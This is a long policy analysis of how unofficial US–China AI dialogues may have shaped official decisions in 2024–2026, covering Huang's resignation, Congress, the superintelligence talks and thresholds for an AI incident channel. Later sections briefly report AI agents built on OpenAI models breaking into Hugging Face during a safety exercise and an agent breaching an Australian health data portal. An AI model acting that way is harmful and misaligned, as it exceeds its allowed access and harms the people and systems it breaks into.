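Customers based in China provided $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to late July 2026. Huang could therefore tell Trump much about what Chinese companies wanted and how they might respond to an export ban. But when he argued for selling them more chips, officials could not easily separate his expert judgement from his interest in the sale. He may have been right about the effects of a ban, but the same argument would have been more persuasive from someone with no financial interest in the sales.

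The heads of companies that build AI models have different interests, because they compete with Chinese developers and have trade secrets to protect. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers want access to American systems to assess their safety, and that people in Washington can easily interpret this as an attempt to obtain sensitive technology. American executives have a commercial reason to agree with that interpretation, so they are a poor choice to carry a proposal for joint inspections, even if they think inspections would make everyone safer.

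A dialogue can't leave out the AI companies, because their staff know the most about how advanced models behave. Participants in the October 2025 meeting wanted more company involvement and proposed a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading AI companies and safety experts, protected from pressures between the two governments. Company researchers might speak more freely there than their chief executives could at a summit, though their employers might still limit what they could say.

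Executives are more believable when they argue against their own interests. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September, which could have cost their companies money. KUNR reports that Sacks backed their warnings and the idea of a slowdown. But he also told technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." That is a fair challenge, since a company can slow its own work without a law. The companies could answer that any one of them that slowed down alone would lose customers to the rest, but that is again an argument from commercial interest.

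Huang's access ended abruptly when he resigned. PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that he stepped down on 12 November after press reports about his private life, and that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. One report said American officials believed an executive he knew at a customer in Singapore was passing information to Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry denied this, and Nvidia said it had no reason to think its secrets or national security had been compromised.

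Trump defended Huang in public and reportedly phoned him to urge him to fight for his job. Three Republican House committee chairs still asked Huang to attend a closed-door briefing. The contacts that make someone useful as an intermediary with China can also make him a suspect at home, and a scientist with Chinese friends and no president to defend him would have noticed that risk.

Four days after Huang resigned, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips. The timing suggests that he had been holding the restrictions back, though the scandal had also made sales to China harder to defend. Nvidia could still sell its H200 chip there under licence, so at least some of the access he had lobbied for remained after he left. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips.

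### What changed when Biden left

Under President Biden, National Security Council (NSC) staff handled both AI policy and the talks with China. The White House's *Readout of White House Roundtable on U.S. Leadership in AI Infrastructure* (2024) lists three senior advisers at one meeting on AI: Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security; and Ben Buchanan, the special adviser on AI. The NSC's senior director for technology and national security had helped lead the American delegation to the official talks in Geneva that May.

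A former official in an unofficial dialogue could therefore get an idea to the right officials by talking to one or two old colleagues. The Americans at the military AI talks in Thailand had such contacts in the Pentagon. Sarah Beran, who was on the NSC staff, used the same route in the other direction.

When Trump's appointees replaced Biden's in January 2025, many of the people the dialogue participants would have called lost their jobs. The participants knew as much about China as before, but an intermediary's value also depends on having contacts in government, and an election can suddenly remove them.

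The official Geneva channel disappeared as well, along with the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing. The channel relied on diplomats and NSC generalists, and no institution with technical knowledge and authority had a stake in keeping it. The government's AI Safety Institute did have technical staff, and it survived under a new name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which supports this explanation. But the new president may also have seen little reason to continue Biden's talks, even if they had been better staffed.

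Officials with technical knowledge could also lose their posts. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Scientists who had hoped to reach the government through Burns lost that contact before they could have arranged a meeting.

Organisers can invite former officials from both parties, so that some participants will still have access to the White House when the presidency changes parties. The drawback is that about half the former officials at any meeting will have few friends in power, though another election can change that, as Clinton's did for von Hippel.

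The dialogues can also continue from one administration to the next. The National Committee's digital economy dialogue met in October 2024, under Biden, and again a year later, under Trump. Its participants asked both governments for contact points that would "survive political transitions", and said unofficial talks were often the only place where serious discussion was happening. They had an interest in saying so, but the Geneva channel had closed by then and the new official talks had not yet begun.

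Chinese participants face a different problem, which is turnover among American officials. Xi has led China since 2012, so a scientist who won his trust early could have kept it through several changes of American president, but might have had to get to know new American officials each time. Trump has described relations with China as depending on two people. He told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Proposals that both men like therefore have a good chance for now, but an American who depends on Trump's goodwill has to get results before Trump leaves office.

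### Why officials distrust calls to slow down

The administration's main objection to restraint is that China would not restrain itself. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries and leading would help the government deal with them. Scott Kupor, one of the force's vice chairs, similarly said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that "there is no magical kill switch" that would stop other countries from advancing if the United States slowed down.

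Trump also argues that police and courts can deal with people who misuse AI, so new regulation would mostly help Chinese companies. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using.

This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, because if Chinese developers carried on, the Americans would give up their lead and the world would still have the dangerous systems, perhaps a little later. It is much weaker against limits that both countries accept and can verify. Someone who brings home a proposal for mutual limits on AI needs to explain how Washington would know that China was complying, as the seismologists did for a test ban.

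Officials may also wonder who benefits from a warning. An American company might hope regulation will hold back its rivals, and a Chinese participant in a dialogue might want Americans to slow down while his own country catches up. These suspicions give an official a reason to put a warning aside, even though they don't show that it's wrong. Kupor is just as wary of companies' reassurances. The government won't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", he said, and the force is considering how to check their safety claims independently.

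The administration does accept some joint measures with China. Bessent said that the agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Americans are therefore likely to get further by presenting an idea as a way to prevent accidents or misunderstandings than by presenting it as a way to slow the technology down, even if the practical steps are much the same.

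### Congress as a second route

Scientists who make no progress with the White House can still try Congress, as their predecessors did under Reagan. Congress will be more receptive in 2027. Democrats won majorities in the November 2026 elections, and Engadget expects them to investigate the AI companies. Some Democrats had already criticized Clayton's force. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

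Republicans in Congress have also acted against the president's wishes. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was threatening to subpoena Huang while Trump was calling him "an honorable guy". If the committee can summon a businessman the president favours, it can also ask officials what they have learned from scientists who talk to China.

A briefing from a scientist as well known as Geoffrey Hinton can convince legislators that a danger deserves attention. To change policy, someone must then turn the warning into a measure legislators can vote on, as Edward Markey did for the test-ban scientists in 1986.

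The test-ban scientists had an easier task because Congress could stop nuclear tests by refusing to pay for them. Private companies pay for most of the development of advanced AI, so Congress would have to pass a law regulating them, and Trump could veto it. KUNR points out that Congress has never passed a broad federal law on AI. Congress also cannot negotiate with Beijing, so it is a poor route for any proposal that needs China's agreement.

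Congress controls CAISI's budget. Asia Society considers CAISI essential to any serious technical exchange with China about advanced models, because it has more experience testing them than any other part of the government. Its agreements with the main American companies are voluntary, and it has to evaluate systems that cost billions of dollars to train. Scientists who want the two countries to compare testing methods could ask Congress to fund more staff for it. The president might accept that more readily than a limit on the companies, since better testing would also help his officials judge Chinese models.

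A second opportunity comes from a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. It expires in December 2026, and industry badly wants it renewed. Scientists could try to use the renewal bill to require reports of serious AI incidents, as supporters of the 1992 testing halt used a spending bill. According to Hindustan Times, the charter of Clayton's force proposes considering whether to make such reports compulsory, so the idea might find support inside the administration. But the law expires before the new majorities take their seats, so scientists would have to persuade the old Congress.

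## Whether unofficial AI talks have changed official decisions

American and Chinese leaders have made four decisions on AI that participants in unofficial dialogues might claim to have influenced. The two governments held talks in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China launched an association for AI safety in February 2025, and in 2026 the two governments began the superintelligence dialogue.

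To judge a claim of influence, we need to know whether the proposal appeared in an unofficial dialogue first, who carried it to officials, whether the official text matches it, and what else could explain the decision.

### Three dialogues and what they proposed

The Brookings Institution, a Washington policy institute, and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two of its American participants, the former officials David Edelman and Ryan Hass, say it kept going when relations were bad because both sides worried that AI could start a conflict neither wanted. Edelman doesn't think Track II can ever claim more access than official talks, but he remembers that officials had no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies. Outsiders can do that work, and governments can use the results or deny any connection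 with them.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent Chinese and Western scientists, who publish what they agree on. The first meeting was in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they proposed agreements under which national AI safety authorities would register models, report incidents and prepare for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants concentrated on keeping advanced systems under human control.

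The National Committee's digital-economy dialogue, whose October 2025 consensus called for official talks and lasting contact points, includes more business people and former officials.

Outsiders can compare the published statements with official documents line by line. Brookings and Tsinghua do more of their work in private, so outsiders have less to compare. Officials can use an idea more easily when they can deny where it came from, but this also makes the dialogue's influence harder to prove.

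### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed on the nuclear statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office. By then, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been discussing the same subject for about five years, and it included people who could take the idea to their governments. Hass had worked on China in the White House, and China's Foreign Ministry relies on Tsinghua experts for advice on AI.

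But neither Edelman nor Hass mentions the statement in their conversation about the dialogue's seven years, even when Hass asks Edelman how he would answer people who doubt that outsiders can help. This is modest evidence that the dialogue did not play a large role in the statement, though they may have kept quiet because their Chinese colleagues would not want public credit for something Xi had decided.

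The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the American government did not need to get the idea from a dialogue. Britain and France made similar commitments, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same.

Why Xi agreed when he did remains unclear. Chinese experts who had spent years in talks with Americans might have told their government that the proposal was not a trick. That would count as influence even if the US government wrote the whole statement. But Xi had other reasons to agree. He keeps tight personal control over China's armed forces and has shown no sign of wanting a machine to launch nuclear weapons, so he gave up little by making the promise. It also gave the two leaders something to announce when they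 could agree on little else.

The dialogue may have made agreement easier or sooner, but the case for this is based on timing and subject matter. Confirming it would require a Chinese or American official to recall that the unofficial talks changed Beijing's answer.

### The safety institute that became an association

The evidence is better for the China AI Safety and Development Association, although it comes mainly from one author. Sheehan traces its origins to 2024, when the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of a network of national AI safety institutes. China did not want to be left out. Foreigners who worked on AI policy told the Chinese that they would need their own institute to be considered for an invitation. Leading Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed their government to create one.

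Through the late summer and autumn, parts of the bureaucracy debated the idea and competed for control of the new body. They settled on an association of existing organisations, which China launched at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It is not formally part of the government, but Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the NDRC, the planning agency that coordinates AI policy.

In this case, an idea passed from foreigners to Chinese experts and then to officials, and the state acted on it within months. The association's leading figures include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who had also taken part in the International Dialogues. Sheehan doesn't say that the advice came from those meetings, and the foreigners he mentions may have given it in an email or at a conference. Parts of his account come from unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted credit.

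The result only partly matches the proposal. The experts wanted a safety institute, but Sheehan says the association is not really equivalent to the British or American institutes in design or duties. It is unclear whether the association has any power its members did not already have. Scott Singer and two co-authors reached a similar view in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment study, finding that the association's main job was to represent China in discussions abroad.

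China's wish to join the network could explain the decision even if China had no concern about safety. It would also explain the association's weak design, since a government that mainly wanted an invitation needed only an organization to send. But the foreigners' advice still mattered on this account, because China learned from it what an invitation required. If so, the advice influenced the decision in the strict sense, since without it China would probably have created the association later or not at all. China did not get what it wanted, though. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 without China, three months before the association existed.

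### Why Geneva had no successor

Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI at their summit in California in November 2023, and their envoys met in Geneva the following May. According to Sheehan, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led a delegation that also included:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the NDRC
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models
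- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission

The Americans came from the NSC, the State Department and, Sheehan believes, the Commerce Department. Neither list includes a university, a company or a policy institute.

Hass calls the meeting "shambolic". He says in the Brookings conversation that it was diplomatically unprepared and that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and results. He was not part of the Biden administration, and he runs a dialogue himself, which gives him some reason to stress preparation. But his account fits with Asia Society's explanation that the talks depended on diplomats and generalists with no technical institution behind them, since people without technical staff are more likely to arrive without an agreed agenda.

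Bad relations between the two countries are a weaker explanation, because Biden and Xi agreed on nuclear weapons six months after Geneva. Biden's officials did not manage to arrange another round in the eight months they had after Geneva, in an election year.

The unofficial talks of the same period could have supplied some of the missing preparation. The American and Chinese experts who met in Thailand that month had learned to write down their definitions first, and the Geneva delegations could have done the same. The delegations also had advice on what to discuss, in a roadmap for the talks that Hass and the China specialist Graham Webster had published at Brookings that January.

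But the Thailand group had no easy way to get its work to the delegations in Geneva. Its American members briefed the Pentagon, and Sheehan's list of delegations includes neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese defence ministry, so what the group told its contacts may not have reached anyone who was going.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The 2026 talks began in a different part of each government. Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, Liao Min, a Chinese vice-minister of finance, was reportedly discussing an AI dialogue with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Sheehan. The presidents then announced that their governments would hold one. Hass expected some progress by September, because the leaders had raised expectations knowing they would soon meet again.

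Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng's team at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters on the evening of 20 September. Bessent said the Americans had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), citing Deutsche Welle.

China's Commerce Ministry announced that this was the first session of a dialogue He and Bessent had established under their existing trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. But the American administration described the November session as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

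At the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the dialogue would cover risks and benefits. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Bessent described the next steps on 10 November at the National Committee's sixtieth anniversary dinner. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke there, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

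Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the last day of the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be, how they would work or when officials would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

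Bessent was more specific on CNBC, saying that AI should never take major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the White House published that statement, whereas the new understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Officers on either side would therefore have no agreed text to follow, and a future president could deny that any commitment existed.

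Trump had also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology in his speech at the summit. He may see no contradiction, because guardrails that he and Xi choose would not come from an international body. But the guardrails have only been announced and are not yet a policy, because nobody has written them down.

Meanwhile, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China on 16 November by limiting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the NSC directed and wrote the rule. Bessent was therefore responsible for cooperation on AI while his own department was drafting the restrictions. Cui Fan, a Beijing economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum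 in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead.

Officials have continued to prepare for another round. Udn reported that the two sides had chosen 27 November as the date, and that their teams had been working online and in person on the agenda, participants and topics. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives officials another deadline.

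### Who proposed these measures first

Unofficial groups had published versions of all the main measures before the governments announced them.

| Measure | Earlier outside proposal | Official step | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks on AI | National Committee dialogue, October 2025 | Presidents agreed, May 2026 | The Geneva precedent; contacts between Bessent and Liao Min |
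| Reporting of AI incidents | International Dialogues, Venice, September 2024 | Governments agreed on a channel, September 2026 | The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026; older crisis hotlines |
| Comparing methods of testing models | Thailand group, 2024, for military systems; Sheehan, 2026 | Bessent said he expected an exchange, November 2026 | Testing that both governments already do |
| Human control of AI | International Dialogues, Shanghai, July 2025 | Xi's remarks and Bessent's account, November 2026 | The 2024 nuclear statement; Xi's calls since 2018 for controllable AI |

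The timing is consistent with influence, but these ideas are fairly obvious. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, so an official worried about accidents could easily think of an incident channel without reading a statement by scientists. More distinctive proposals would be better evidence. The Venice statement also called for governments to register models and to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger action, but neither proposal appears in the published September agreement. If officials had worked from the Venice statement, we might expect the agreement to reflect some of its less obvious proposals.

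The October 2025 consensus has the same problem. Its participants asked for government talks and wanted contact points that would survive a change of government. The governments opened talks but did not adopt such contact points. The superintelligence dialogue depends on two men, Bessent and He, and on a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

Sheehan's recommendation is closer to the official wording. In his essay on Chinese AI policy, he suggested that the two countries discuss best practices in testing models for cross-border threats, and Bessent later used similar language. Sheehan had also named He Lifeng as Bessent's most logical counterpart, but this looks more like good forecasting than influence, because Bessent and He were already negotiating about trade and Sheehan inferred He's role from Bessent's.

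No participant in the three dialogues appears by name in the published accounts of the 2026 delegations. The move from diplomats to economic officials probably also made some participants' contacts less useful. A Tsinghua scholar who advises the Foreign Ministry could have briefed the leaders of the Chinese delegation in 2024, but in 2026 He Lifeng's economic team is in charge. Former NSC officials face a similar problem with the Treasury. The National Committee has the clearest link, since Bessent chose to describe his plans at its dinner. That shows only that he was willing to speak to its members.

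### What the leaders wanted for themselves

Trump and Xi both had reasons to talk about AI that were unrelated to unofficial dialogues. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Trump had also replaced his cyber director after a series of technology outages in the United States. When he announced the joint guardrails, he said of superintelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super," a view he could have formed from news coverage.

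Trump's change of position fits this explanation better than it fits slow persuasion. At the end of September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails, and by 20 November he was announcing some. Participants in the dialogues had been making much the same arguments for years, so the dialogues can't by themselves explain a change that took eight weeks. They could have given officials a ready-made proposal when Trump wanted one, as the Soviet institutes did for Gorbachev, but nobody has identified who would have passed it on.

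Xi had been calling for controllable AI since 2018, and the talks suited his broader aim of stable relations with Washington. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman described them as part of a relationship based on respect and reciprocity. At the same news conference, he promoted a central role for the United Nations in governing AI. The May agreement therefore served China's diplomacy even if its leaders had learned nothing about AI from the scientists.

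Participants mostly don't claim that the unofficial talks changed official decisions. Edelman describes ideas that governments "can choose to walk away" from. Singer makes a stronger claim, that Xi borrowed a phrase from the Venice statement, but the evidence for it is weak.

Hass adds that progress comes in jumps, and that some meetings seem to achieve nothing. This is plausible and matches the long wait before Soviet scientists' ideas became policy, but it is hard to disprove, because someone running a useless dialogue could say the same. A fairer test would count the proposals that failed as well as those that resemble later policy.

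Many proposals from unofficial talks have failed so far. Neither government has adopted the red lines proposed in Beijing as a joint commitment, although Chinese regulators now list loss of human control among the risks they consider. The September agreement does not mention the international research on verifying safety claims that the Venice participants wanted. The governments built their talks around economic officials and did not include the company dialogue on loss of control that the National Committee's participants had wanted. China has formed an association rather than the safety institute its experts asked for.

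The measures that governments adopted did not require either country to delay a model, admit a foreign inspector or reveal how a system works. The proposals they did not adopt would have imposed limits or allowed outside checks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former NSC official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear. If he is right, leaders might accept only the proposals that constrain them little, even when participants in the talks have excellent access to them.

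### Authority in one office and knowledge in another

Asia Society's 2026 analysis instead argues that the results have been modest because neither government has a body that combines technical knowledge of advanced AI with access to the leaders who make decisions. CAISI, the American government's model-testing centre, has the knowledge but lacks authority, the Treasury has authority but lacks the knowledge, and China's Foreign Ministry has little of either.

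The history of the two sets of talks supports part of this argument. Six Chinese bodies, several of which work on AI, took part in the Geneva talks, and nothing followed. Bessent and He, who are not AI specialists, had an agreement on an incident channel four months after the Beijing summit. Their authority seems to have been enough to reach an agreement in principle. The two sides have not yet publicly defined what the channel is for, which is work that needs technical staff.

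Leaders could deal with this by agreeing on a principle first and bringing in specialists later, but they may never bring them in. Asia Society found that American officials have had little serious contact with China's AI safety researchers. Bessent also has only a small staff. Dialogue participants could help fill this gap because they know researchers on both sides who could do the technical work, but a gatekeeper at the Treasury or on He's team would still have to accept it.

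### Where outside advice could still matter

Hass thinks both sides need to agree on an agenda before they meet, and he suggests including AI's ability to amplify cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. Edelman adds the danger that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. About three months later, in September, Bessent listed very similar topics, along with AI agents that nobody can control. The overlap may reflect their influence, but officials could have picked up the same concerns elsewhere. Hass was describing issues that already seemed prominent, and Edelman had heard about the biological danger from Chinese and other contacts.

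Outsiders have kept making suggestions in public. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. This was three days before the planned round, probably too late to change its agenda, but the article could still affect the agenda of a later round. Such articles also give historians a dated record of a proposal, which a private conversation does not.

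The agenda for talks on military AI also needs work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. A Track II group could write such scenarios without secret information. Officials could then settle which decisions must stay with a human, a question Trump and Xi left open in Shenzhen.

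Outsiders could do more technical work on testing methods. Bessent has spoken of exchanging best practices, but two laboratories can test for the same danger and get different results because they use different tasks or give the model different tools. Without access to either country's secret systems, scientists from both countries could separately test an openly available model, compare their results and find out why they differ. They would have to avoid publishing tests that teach people how to make a model more dangerous, the kind of risk Guest and Williams warned about.

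Chinese participants may be well placed to help here, especially those with ties to the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Cyberspace Administration's working group on AI safety. But Sheehan expects the most important measures to be domestic, with at most light coordination between the two countries. On that view, a shared test would matter if regulators in Beijing or companies in California started using it, even if the two governments signed no agreement.

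The most immediate opportunity for unofficial talks to influence official decisions is in defining a reportable incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Specialists have suggested several thresholds, and the choice makes a large difference.

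Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, because the agents broke into an American company's systems. The breach of the Australian portal would not, even though it involved a government's health data and an agent from the same developer. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither incident would clearly qualify by that standard. Bessent's phrase, a threat to national security, could include both or neither, depending on who interprets it.

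A low threshold for reporting would give each side early warning but might overwhelm officials with minor reports. It would also reveal weaknesses in each country's systems to the other government, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A high threshold would avoid these problems, but the first message might arrive only after people had been hurt.

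Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, suggests separating accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that receives a warning needs this distinction to decide whether to help or retaliate. She says that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, both leaders should be told quickly. The channel would then need a rule for when a technician can bypass several layers of officials, and neither government has published one.

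Technical staff would have to apply these definitions, and Triolo suggests they could work in existing safety institutions. CAISI is the obvious American candidate. The Chinese association would be a natural counterpart if it had its own staff and authority, but there is little sign so far that it does.

These public suggestions would make influence easier to detect here than in the earlier cases, because Triolo, Chan and Sisson published different thresholds and categories before the governments published any. If the official definition separates research accidents from attacks, or uses unauthorised access as its trigger, historians will have a specific idea to trace back through the Treasury or He Lifeng's team. If it only commits each side to reporting serious incidents, they will learn very little about which officials listened to the suggestions.
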